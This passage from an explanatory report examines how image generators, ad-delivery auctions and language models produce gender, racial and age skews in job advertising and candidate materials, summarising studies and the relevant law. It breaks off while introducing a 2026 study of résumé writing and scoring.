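Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proved that this can make balanced output impossible. Their theorem compares the embedding of a plain prompt, such as "nurse", with that of "woman nurse". In simplified form, it states:

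if distance("nurse", "woman nurse") ≤ ε ÷ (L × √T), then the pictures for the two prompts differ by at most ε

Here ε ranges from 0, for two identical distributions of pictures, to 1, for two with nothing in common. L is the most the network's estimate can change when the embedding moves by one unit, and T is the length of the denoising process. If the embeddings are close enough, the network receives nearly the same clue for both prompts, so it must produce nearly the same pictures. Since pictures of female nurses and male nurses hardly overlap, few of the pictures for "nurse" can show men. With ε at 0.1, the pictures for "nurse" would differ from those for "man nurse" by at least 0.8.

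The theorem applies only when the two embeddings are extremely close, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. If L is 10, T is 4 and ε is 0.1, the distance can be at most 0.005, on a scale where two unrelated prompts are about 1.4 apart. Real encoders are unlikely to place "nurse" and "woman nurse" that close together. The theorem shows that an extreme bias in the embedding rules out balanced pictures, but not how much a moderate bias matters.

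The researchers tested a moderate bias by training a small diffusion model from scratch on 12,000 pictures each of nurses, philosophers and people in general. Exactly half of each set showed women. They encoded the prompts with an older word embedding, made from news articles, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman", "philosopher" is closer to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both. Each picture served as an example of several words, such as "woman", "nurse" and "person" for a picture of a female nurse.

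| Prompt | Pictures with a clear subject | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

The generated images are biased in the same direction as the word embedding, even though the training pictures were balanced within each occupation. This is probably because the network responds similarly to words that are close together in the embedding, so what it learned about "woman" affects how it draws a "nurse".

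The evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. An unbiased model would by chance produce a split as uneven as the nurses' about one time in 18, and one as uneven as the philosophers' about one time in four. The pictures were also only 64 pixels wide, and the reviewers discarded many because they couldn't make out a person, a gender or the right occupation. If male nurses were harder to recognize, discarding those pictures would itself have raised the share of women. The training pictures came from Stable Diffusion, which may have made one gender's pictures more varied than the other's. The experiment is well designed to isolate the embedding's effect, but someone should repeat it with more and larger pictures.

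Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the skew measured in the audits. A shift from 50 to 60 percent would not be enough to make a generator trained on balanced data show 97 percent of programmers as men.

Biased embeddings can also distort the tests that developers use to compare generators. One common test, CLIPScore, turns the prompt and the picture into embeddings and measures how similar they are. Kuchlous and colleagues found that pictures of male medical staff scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female staff for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5 percent higher than a balanced one.

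Suppose a picture of a female nurse scores 0.70 and an equally good picture of a male nurse scores 0.64. A generator that draws only women averages 0.70, and one that draws equal numbers of men and women averages 0.67. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher would choose the stereotyped one without looking at gender. Kuchlous and colleagues largely removed the male nurse's disadvantage by comparing each picture with the phrases "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the better score.

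### Guidance

A diffusion model that relies only on its ordinary noise estimates often follows the prompt loosely. To correct this, the software makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = blank estimate + w × (prompt estimate − blank estimate)

The number w is the guidance scale. At 0 the software ignores the prompt, and at 1 it uses the prompt with no exaggeration. Stable Diffusion 1.5 defaults to 7.5, which makes pictures match the prompt much better but less varied.

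Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split a generator's bias into two parts:

total bias = model bias + guidance bias

Model bias is the output minus the target at a chosen reference guidance scale. Guidance bias is the further change in output when the user moves to another scale. Suppose the target is 50 percent women, and a generator produces 40 percent at the reference scale and 25 percent at the user's scale. The model bias is −10 points and the guidance bias is −15, for a total of −25.

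Guidance can create an imbalance because it works like a power. If every picture within a group fits the prompt equally well, then

ratio of the groups at scale w = ratio at scale 0 × (relative fit)^w

Suppose an image generator produces men and women equally often when it ignores the prompt, and pictures of men fit "carpenter" 1.2 times as well as pictures of women. At a guidance scale of 7.5, it would produce 1.2^7.5, or about 3.9, men for every woman.

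| Guidance scale | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 7.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 12.5 | 91% | 9% |

The same arithmetic shows why balancing each occupation may not be enough. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of male and female carpenters, but women make up 55 percent of the whole collection. Because women outnumber men in the rest of the data, a picture of a man is 1.22 times as likely to show a carpenter as a picture of a woman is. The output is evenly split at a scale of 1, but at 7.5 about 79 percent of the carpenters are men.

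This formula describes the mix of pictures that guidance aims for, which the actual process only approximates. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with handwritten digits in place of occupations and the colors red and green in place of genders. Depending on the digit, 20 to 80 percent of the training examples were red. At a guidance scale of 1, the color shares in the output were within 2 percentage points of those in the training data, and the gap widened as the scale rose. In another version, a separate classifier provided the guidance. When they replaced it with one trained on reversed colors, the same diffusion model amplified the opposite color. Because only the guidance changed, this is strong evidence that guidance can cause amplification by itself.

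They then measured the effect on pictures of workers in 33 occupations. The figures below are the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across five guidance scales, averaged over the occupations. FLUX.2 is a recent generator from Black Forest Labs. The other two are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that researchers had already adjusted to reduce gender bias at a guidance scale of 7.5.

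| Generator | Drift with ordinary guidance | Drift with the proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 15.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Debiased by editing the network | 13.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Debiased by fine-tuning | 19.3 points | 9.4 points |

A debiased generator can therefore pass an audit at its default scale and lose some of its balance when a user changes the scale. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by fine-tuning one model across the whole range of scales. The drift fell from 19.3 to 12.0 points, but the average distance from equal shares rose from 14.1 to 16.5.

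Their own fix, StayFair, changes the blank prompt instead. Guidance pushes the picture away from what the blank prompt would produce, so a blank prompt that leans toward women pushes the result toward men. StayFair shifts the blank prompt's embedding toward "male" or "female" until each group's share of the pictures is about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. The researchers had to find the right shift for each prompt by generating test pictures. A faster version needs only ten test pictures but reduces the drift less.

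StayFair hardly changed measures of picture quality, but it leaves most of the model's bias in place. At the worst guidance scale, the average occupation in FLUX.2 was 44.3 percentage points from equal shares with ordinary guidance and 36.0 points with StayFair, a split of about 86 to 14. An employer who wants balanced pictures would need to correct the model as well.

The blank prompt may also help explain why generators exaggerate men's majorities more than women's. In FLUX.2, raising the scale increased the majority's share in 96 percent of the tests on occupations where most American workers are men, but in only 40 percent of those where most are women. Kim and colleagues traced this to a blank prompt that leaned toward women, and the difference shrank when they shifted the prompt toward men. They suggest that the lean could be a side effect of the developer's attempts to rebalance the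 data, but FLUX.2's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

This account does not fit every generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5's blank prompt appears to lean toward men, which by the same logic should push more occupations toward women. Yet 77 percent of the workers it depicted in Gupta and Brown's audit were men. Its imbalance probably comes mainly from the training pictures and their captions.

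Seshadri and colleagues found little amplification when they used training captions as prompts, even though they left guidance on. One possible reason is that guidance pushes the pictures for some captions toward men and for others toward women, so the effects partly cancel out in the average. If an employer used the same short prompt again and again, guidance would push the pictures the same way every time.

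### Sampler settings

The sampler determines how many steps the software takes from static to picture, and whether it adds fresh noise along the way. Users normally choose these settings for speed and quality. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also affect bias when the trained network stays the same.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated pictures from the prompt "a portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent and generally rose with the number of steps, which means the number of women fell from 51 in every 1,000 pictures to 13. Picture quality improved at first and then leveled off, but the share of men kept rising.

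Roos and colleagues suggest that when a generator uses few steps, each step has to make a larger change, which causes approximation errors early in the process. These errors push some images off the most common path, and the later steps clean up those images without returning them to the majority group. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis.

Their tests on smaller models help to show when the bias enters. They trained one model on images of digits with colored backgrounds, in which 90 percent of the examples had the usual color for that digit. Adding more fresh noise made the usual color more common. Noise had almost no effect on the bias at the very beginning or end of the process, so the model apparently settled the color in between, after the first rough shapes and before the fine detail.

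In these small models, the same network produced output that was less biased than its data with low guidance and few steps, and more biased with high guidance. This makes it harder to say what the model itself has learned. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to the true answer, whereas Kim and colleagues measure an ordinary model's own bias at a guidance scale of 1. An auditor who reports a single figure for a generator's bias should also give the guidance scale, the sampler and the number of steps.

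An employer can do little to reduce the gender imbalance by changing the number of steps. Even the best setting in the lawyer test produced about 19 men for every woman.

### Balanced faces without a prompt

Text embeddings and guidance need a prompt, so neither can explain an imbalance in a model that doesn't take one. In *Gaussian Harmony*, Pal, Kannan and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models to draw faces without a prompt, using sets of faces that were exactly half men and half women. The model drew more men when the faces came from FairFace, a public collection, and more women when they came from another collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ. An earlier study by Perera and Patel also found that face generators could become unbalanced after training on balanced data.

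Both models learned from equal numbers of men and women, so the gender distribution of the training data cannot explain the direction of their bias, although Pal and colleagues say that it does. Some other difference between the two training sets must be responsible. For example, the men's pictures in one set might be more alike, and so easier for a network to learn. The researchers did not test this or any other explanation.

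The measurements may also be inaccurate. A program labeled the generated faces, and if it mistook more women for men than the reverse, the results would show a surplus of men even in balanced output. The researchers used the same program for both collections and got opposite results, so a constant error can't explain both. But the program could make different mistakes on the two kinds of picture, especially if the generated faces were blurry. Having people label a sample of the faces would test for this, and training each model several times on the same pictures would show whether the imbalance goes the same way each time.

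## How does a job advertisement come to be aimed at one group?

The joinery firm now has a text and a picture for its carpenter advertisement and wants to run it on a social media platform. The advertisement can end up aimed at men in four ways:

- The firm tells the platform to leave women out of the audience.
- The text suggests a man, with a word such as "craftsman" or with heavily agentic wording.
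- The picture shows a man.
- The platform's delivery system predicts that men will respond more often, or finds them cheaper to reach.

The firm can check its audience settings, text and picture before it pays for anything. It cannot control delivery in the same way, and it may never find out that few women saw the advertisement. These routes overlap, because delivery systems use the text and picture to predict who will respond.

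### What the employer chooses

Until 2019, Facebook let employers target job advertisements by age or gender. Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, describe investigations that found employers, including a moving company and a police department, advertising jobs only to men. Some employers advertised for financial analysts only to people aged 25 to 36. Elsewhere, some employers still state a preference in the text of the advertisement. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found a stated preference in about 2 percent of 332,044 postings on an Indian government job portal.

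After 2019 an employer could still reach a one-sided audience by uploading a list of current staff and asking Facebook to find similar users. If most of the staff are men, most of the similar users probably will be too. For job advertisements, Facebook offered a version of this tool, Special Ad Audiences, that did not use characteristics such as age to find matches. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared the two versions and found a similar skew in both, with Special Ad Audiences only slightly more balanced. Special Ad Audiences presumably still used other information about users that correlates with the excluded characteristics.

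Pictures are harder to regulate. In January 2023, Rao and Korolova collected Facebook job advertisements for truck drivers and nurses. Among advertisers whose pictures included people, 57 percent of the 159 seeking truck drivers showed only men, and 42 percent of the 259 seeking nurses showed only women. Rao and Korolova argue that choosing pictures of one gender is almost the same as targeting that gender.

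The figures look less extreme when compared with the workforce. About 92 percent of American truck drivers are men, so an advertiser who photographed five drivers at random would get all men about two thirds of the time. Among the truck-driver advertisers with the most pictures, 83 percent of the pictures of people showed men. For the matching group of nurse advertisers, 71 percent showed women, while 88 percent of American nurses are women. The pictures follow the stereotype of each job, but less strongly than photographs of the actual staff would.

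### How an auction can skew an open audience

Each time a user opens a page with room for an advertisement, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that user. Facebook's formula for the auction is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

and the advertisement with the highest total value appears. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Most advertisers set only a budget, and the platform's software bids for them.

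Suppose the software bids $2 per click for the carpenter advertisement, and ad quality adds half a cent. If the system predicts that a man has a 1.5 percent chance of clicking and a woman a 1 percent chance, the advertisement is worth 3.5 cents when a man is looking and 2.5 cents when a woman is. The table compares this with a second case, in which both have a 1.5 percent chance but other advertisers bid more to reach women.

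| Case | Viewer | Carpenter advertisement | Strongest rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men more likely to click | Man | 3.5 cents | 3 cents | Carpenter |
| Men more likely to click | Woman | 2.5 cents | 3 cents | Rival |
| Women in greater demand | Man | 3.5 cents | 3 cents | Carpenter |
| Women in greater demand | Woman | 3.5 cents | 4 cents | Rival |

In both cases only men see the advertisement, although the firm did not restrict the audience. In the first, the system predicts a modest difference between men and women, and this leads the auction to exclude women completely. In the second, the system predicts no difference, and a cosmetics company's bids alone keep women from seeing the advertisement. In practice, rival bids vary from moment to moment, so audiences are seldom this one-sided.

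### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence of the second case. In 191 countries, they ran a Facebook advertisement targeted at both men and women over 18, with the words "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Facebook showed it to men 2.53 million times and to women 1.98 million times, or 28 percent more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, it was shown to men 45 percent more often.

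Women clicked on the advertisement 0.167 percent of the times they were shown it, against 0.131 percent for men, so they did not seem less interested. The gap in how often men and women were shown the advertisement was also unrelated to how many women in a country worked or went to school, which makes it less likely that the system had learned local prejudices. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that price was the cause. Advertisers pay more to reach women, partly because women control much household spending, so an advertisement with the same maximum bid for everyone loses more of the auctions for women. Men also saw a similar campaign more often than women did on three other platforms.

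The click rates are only indirect evidence for the price explanation, because they come from women the system chose to show the advertisement to, who may have been more interested than other women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran one advertisement at daily budgets from $1 to $50, keeping its content and target audience the same. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw it at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high ones. A small joinery firm may therefore reach an audience with a smaller share of women than a large competitor does with an identical advertisement.

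### What the system infers from the advertisement

Two advertisements with the same budget and audience, running at the same time, can reach different people, and price cannot explain the difference. Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's system selects viewers based on who clicks or on the content alone. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. When the audience was all American adults, men made up about 58 percent of those shown the masculine pictures and 44 percent of those shown the feminine ones. Viewers could not have caused this difference, because they could not tell the pictures apart. Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and predicted who would be interested.

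The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and aimed all the advertisements at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw them were 90 percent male for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 percent Black for taxi-driver jobs.

The racial figures are less certain than the gender ones. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others. They then inferred viewers' race from their location. They repeated the test with the regions swapped for housing advertisements but not for job advertisements, so some of the apparent racial differences in the job results could be regional. Each job also had its own text, pictures and link, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

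### A face in the picture

Comparing photographs of different people does not isolate the effect of their race or gender, because the photographs differ in other ways too. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) reports a test with 24 Instagram advertisements in which cropping the pictures changed the share of women in the audience much more than skin color did. Women made up 39 percent of the viewers of cropped pictures of light-skinned people and 84 percent of the viewers of uncropped ones. For pictures of dark-skinned people, the figures were 53 and 80 percent.

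Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, used computer-generated faces, adjusting each one to look Black or white, male or female, while keeping the pose, clothing and background nearly the same. The control was imperfect, since changing a face from male to female also tended to widen its smile. In test advertisements that were not for jobs, pictures of Black adults reached an audience that was 81 percent Black on average, while pictures of white adults reached one that was 50 percent Black.

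The researchers then put the faces on pictures of workplaces for the same 11 jobs that Ali and colleagues had used. Showing a Black face instead of a white one raised the Black share of the audience by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The increase was 14.1 points for women's faces and 7 points for men's. The average increase was about a third of the gap in the simpler test, probably because the job itself also affected who saw the ad. For a lumber job, the audience was 55 percent Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28 percent when it showed a white man.

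Changing the gender of the face had no significant effect on the share of women who saw the job advertisements. The comparison used 22 pairs, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, a joinery firm that shows a woman at the workbench cannot assume that Facebook will show the vacancy to more women, even if the women who see it find it more inviting.

Rao and Korolova use the lumber result to argue that delivery can greatly amplify a slight imbalance in pictures, but by their arithmetic the audience would be almost as skewed if the pictures were balanced. They imagine an employer who runs 100 such advertisements, 51 showing white men and 49 showing Black men. The combined audience would be 58.8 percent white, so a 2-point difference in the pictures would seem to become a 17.5-point difference in the audience. With 50 pictures of each, the audience would still be 58.5 percent white, so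 the imbalance in the pictures adds only 0.3 points.

### Could qualifications explain the skew?

A platform could defend showing a lumber job mostly to men by pointing out that more men have worked in the industry. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defense with pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications at employers with different shares of women. If the system chose audiences by qualifications alone, both advertisements in a pair should reach similar audiences.

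| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% female at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% female at jewelry stores) |

The researchers used gender-neutral texts and pictures, ran each pair of advertisements at the same time, and repeated the test on three separate audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew that matched the existing workforces. For example, the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one, although both offered driving jobs.

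In those campaigns, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advertisement. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing to maximize reach, but can't count on removing it.

The experiment shows that qualifications do not explain the difference, but it does not identify the cause. Women may have clicked more often on earlier Instacart advertisements, including ones for groceries, and the system may have applied that pattern to the company's job advertisements. Past clicks on a company's advertisements would be a poor reason to tell fewer men about a driving job at Instacart, or fewer women about one at Domino's.

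On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and only barely. This is limited evidence of equal treatment. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, and could not do so for 31 to 44 percent of viewers in the runs they describe in detail. In one of these runs, women made up 49 percent of the viewers whose gender could be inferred for Domino's and 54 percent for Instacart. That gap is in the same direction as Facebook's, but it could easily be due to chance because each advertisement had fewer than 500 such viewers.

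### Meta's correction to its delivery system

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which it later extended voluntarily to job advertisements. The Facebook job experiments described above all predate that extension, so their figures may not hold for American job advertisements today.

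The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's showings with its share of all the showings that the eligible audience receives. For gender, the measure is

variance = ½ × (difference in men's share + difference in women's share)

If men and women each account for half of the eligible showings, but men get 80 percent of the carpenter advertisement's actual showings, the variance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. The settlement requires that 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings have a gender variance of no more than 0.1.

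*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the system, which compared the same advertisements with and without it. The system reduced variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. In effect, Meta made advertisers pay more per person reached in exchange for fairer delivery, and some people no longer saw the vacancy.

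The measure can miss unequal reach because it counts showings rather than people. Suppose 600 men see the carpenter advertisement once each and 200 women see it three times each. Both groups get 600 showings and the variance is zero, yet three times as many men as women know about the job. This could realistically happen, since the women who saw Lambrecht and Tucker's advertisement tended to see it more often than the men did. A platform can also lower the variance by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to any more women.

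Imana and colleagues avoided the higher cost by dividing the advertising budget between groups. Their advertisements reached more people in every group than with Meta's system, and at a lower cost.

### When a language model judges relevance

Search engines can also choose advertisements using what the user has just typed, information that social media platforms usually lack. Companies increasingly use language models to judge how well an advertisement matches a search. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested two such models at Microsoft, GPT-4o and a version of the open model Qwen-7B fine-tuned on 700,000 examples to estimate the probability that an advertisement is relevant.

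The researchers kept each advertisement fixed and changed only the group named in an invented search, such as "Jobs for female" or "Jobs for male". These are the fine-tuned model's scores for three real job advertisements:

| Group named in the search | Engineering | Nursing | Waiting tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.270 | 0.871 | – |
| Women | 0.369 | 0.862 | – |
| Males | 0.867 | 0.246 | – |
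| White people | 0.581 | – | 0.617 |
| Black people | 0.398 | – | 0.689 |
| African Americans | 0.423 | – | 0.603 |
| Young adults | 0.373 | – | 0.944 |
| People aged 22 to 35 | 0.893 | – | 0.933 |
| Middle-aged or older adults | 0.106 | – | 0.658 |

The fact that the engineering job is open to everybody does not explain why it scores poorly as a match for a search about jobs for women. If it did, the job should match a search about jobs for men equally poorly, and the nursing scores should not be the other way round. The gender gap also remains when the wording changes. For the engineering job, the scores for "females" and "women" differ by 0.1, while "females" scores about 0.6 below "males" and "women" about 0.5 below.

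The age scores fail the same check. "Young adults" and "people aged 22 to 35" describe much the same people, yet their engineering scores are 0.52 apart, almost as far apart as the scores for females and males. An auditor who tested only "young adults" would have reported that the model rates young people as unsuited to engineering, but testing only the age range would have reversed that finding. Perhaps the age range sounds like a requirement from a professional job posting, but the researchers did not test why the scores differ.

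Each score in the table is a single prediction, and Microsoft shifted the published figures by undisclosed constants, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-4o showed the same gender pattern, rating the engineering advertisement "bad" in about 7 of 10 attempts for females and none for males. The racial pattern was reversed, with the engineering advertisement rated "bad" more often for white people than for Black people. The researchers chose these GPT-4o examples for their large differences, so the examples do not represent the model's average behavior.

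Few people type their own gender or race into a job search, so the tests with real searches may matter more in practice. Wang and colleagues translated 2,000 pairs of searches and advertisements into other languages. The fine-tuned model's average score was 66.7 percent in English, 54.4 percent in Chinese and 71.3 percent in Finnish. If a search engine used these scores to decide what to show, someone searching in Chinese might see fewer vacancies than someone making the same search in English. In another test of 878 job advertisements, both models rated an advertisement higher when it carried the name of a large job platform than when it carried the name of a smaller one. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much these differences change what users see.

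### Tools that write and choose the advertisement

The joinery firm might not write its own advertisement. Google and Meta both offer tools that generate alternative texts and create or alter pictures. Their systems can also run several versions of an advertisement and more often show the ones that get the best response.

This could join the four routes into a loop. Suppose the tool makes ten pictures for the carpenter advertisement, and eight show men because the image generator tends to depict carpenters as men. The delivery system predicts that men will be more interested and shows the advertisement mostly to them. If those men click more often on pictures of other men, the system drops the two pictures of women. The firm may have reasonably found the set of ten acceptable, without knowing which ones the system would keep. The researchers in the delivery experiments made their own advertisements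 and kept them fixed, so their results don't show how strong such a loop would be.

### What the law covers

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies from publishing a job notice that indicates a preference based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The exception is when religion, sex or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job. "Handsome young man wanted" breaks this rule, and a picture might too. Under the similar law on housing, courts ask what an ordinary reader would understand from an advertisement. Rao and Korolova argue that the same standard could reasonably apply to job advertisements whose pictures show only one group.

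The case is harder when a platform shows an advertisement mostly to men but the advertisement itself indicates no preference. Imana and colleagues consider it unclear whether Title VII applies to advertising platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, but it may not cover a skew that comes entirely from the platform's own software. Real Women in Trucking has filed a charge against Meta on this issue, citing more than 75 job advertisements that Facebook delivered mainly to men. One, for truck drivers in North Carolina, had an audience that was 5 percent female.

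The European Union's AI Act addresses delivery more directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

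Equality law already covers how platforms show job advertisements. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed them to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October and classed the practice as indirect discrimination, which requires no intent to exclude. Both cases began with test advertisements by the campaign group Global Witness. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

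### When aiming at a group widens access

An employer whose carpenters are all men has good reason to make sure women hear about a vacancy. Kaplan and colleagues cite research finding that job advertisements with more diverse pictures drew more interest from minority candidates without discouraging others. Some employers seem to act on this. Rao and Korolova compared the pictures in job advertisements from 15 large advertisers with the American workforce in the same occupations. Ten of the advertisers, including the New York police, showed a clearly higher share of women than the workforce had.

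Rules against exclusion can hinder efforts to balance an advertisement's audience. Lambrecht and Tucker tried advertising to men and women separately so that they could pay the higher price of reaching women and show the advertisement to equal numbers of each. The platform rejected the advertisement because it considered targeting a job at one gender a breach of federal law.

Aiming a job advertisement at one group can widen or narrow access, depending on what else the employer does. If the joinery firm pays for a general advertisement and adds a second one designed to appeal to women, more women hear about the job and men lose little or nothing. If it runs only the second, it may replace one narrow audience with another. A rule applied to each advertisement separately treats the second advertisement the same way in both cases. Meta's correction has this problem. It pushes the audience for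 every job advertisement back toward the mix of people eligible to see it, so it would work against the extra advertisement for women as well as the one that reached mostly men.

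## What do models write about candidates of different groups?

People who answer the carpenter advertisement may also use a language model to write a résumé and cover letter. Jobseekers ask models which jobs to apply for and how much pay to request. A former boss might use one to write a reference, and a recruiter might use one to write a short note on each candidate. Many of these requests leave out facts. If the former boss types "write a reference for Emily, who worked here as a carpenter for three years", the model has to invent almost everything else about Emily, and her name can influence what it invents.

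### Reference letters and job suggestions

Research from 2009, cited by Keita and colleagues, documented gender bias in reference letters written by people. Wan and colleagues (2023) then found it in letters written by language models, in a paper whose title begins *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. Both descriptions are compliments, but "role model" is more useful to somebody applying for a senior job. *What's in a Name?* also reported experimental evidence of gender bias in ChatGPT's letters.

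A test of a newer model found much less bias. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, gave ChatGPT-5.0 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for training posts in orthopaedic surgery, with only the name and pronouns changed within each pair. A word-counting program found no significant difference in the letters' length or in four broad measures of style, and only small differences in some of 28 narrower word categories. With that many categories, one or two would probably differ by chance. But 30 pairs can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about half a standard deviation, so the result is decent evidence against a strong bias in this model's letters for one profession but can't rule out a modest one.

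Salinas and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA consistently suggested low-paying jobs to Mexican workers and tended to recommend secretarial work to women. As Keita and colleagues point out, a model that does this narrows people's opportunities without any explicit decision. If a model never mentions carpentry to a woman with the right skills, an auditor has no rejection to examine.

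In 2026, researchers in Turin asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, balanced by gender, age, experience and field. The job titles and industries did not differ significantly between men and women, but the descriptions did, with more emotional and empathetic adjectives for the women and more strategic and analytical ones for the men. With only 12 candidates of each gender, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the suggested jobs. If the adjectives end up in a recruiter's note, they could affect a later decision even when the suggested jobs are the same.

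### Résumés for people who don't exist

A model has to invent even more when it is asked for a complete résumé. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. Each prompt gave one of 54 occupations and one of 32 names, and the researchers requested 20 résumés for each combination. They matched the men's and women's names for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

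On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. Compared with 2,700 résumés that ChatGPT wrote without a name or gender, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. In another set, ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, and the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the choice of names doesn't explain the gap. The actual workforce doesn't explain it either, because American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

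Training data are a likely source of this bias. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in several picture collections used to train AI systems, and that nine language models trained on internet text linked women with youth. For one of these models, GPT-2 Large, they placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on a scale from female to male and another from young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. But GPT-2 is much older than GPT-4o mini, which wrote the résumés, and the researchers couldn't examine GPT-4o mini's training data or compare the model with its base model. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025), Guilbeault also calls human-generated data the likely source, but says the full causal explanation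 is probably complex.

ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older men got the highest scores, and young women scored above young men, but the differences were small. After the researchers accounted for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so the 1.6-year gap would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point. Each year also raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, a difference of 1.2 points over 30 years. That could still matter to an employer who ranks applicants, because the average scores were all in the mid-90s and a single point could separate many applicants.

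The scores do not show that ChatGPT would rate the same résumé differently under a man's name and a woman's. It was scoring résumés it had written itself, and those for older men may have described better jobs as well as longer careers. This may also explain why the result seems to contradict the experiment by Bone and colleagues, in which most models became biased against older candidates after post-training. The older candidates in that experiment had no more achievements than the younger ones, and a model could reward experience while still penalizing age.

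Race can also affect the details a model makes up. In an earlier audit of GPT-3.5, résumés for Asian and Hispanic names included signs of immigration, such as foreign degrees and non-native English. An applicant born and educated in Chicago would probably notice a foreign degree. A vaguer detail, such as "good working knowledge of English", is easier to miss and could keep the applicant from getting an interview.

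### When models both write and score the résumé

*Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, examined the two stages separately. The researchers, from Bocconi University in Milan, used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender and kept the other conditions the same. Then they had models score the applicants and suggest salaries.

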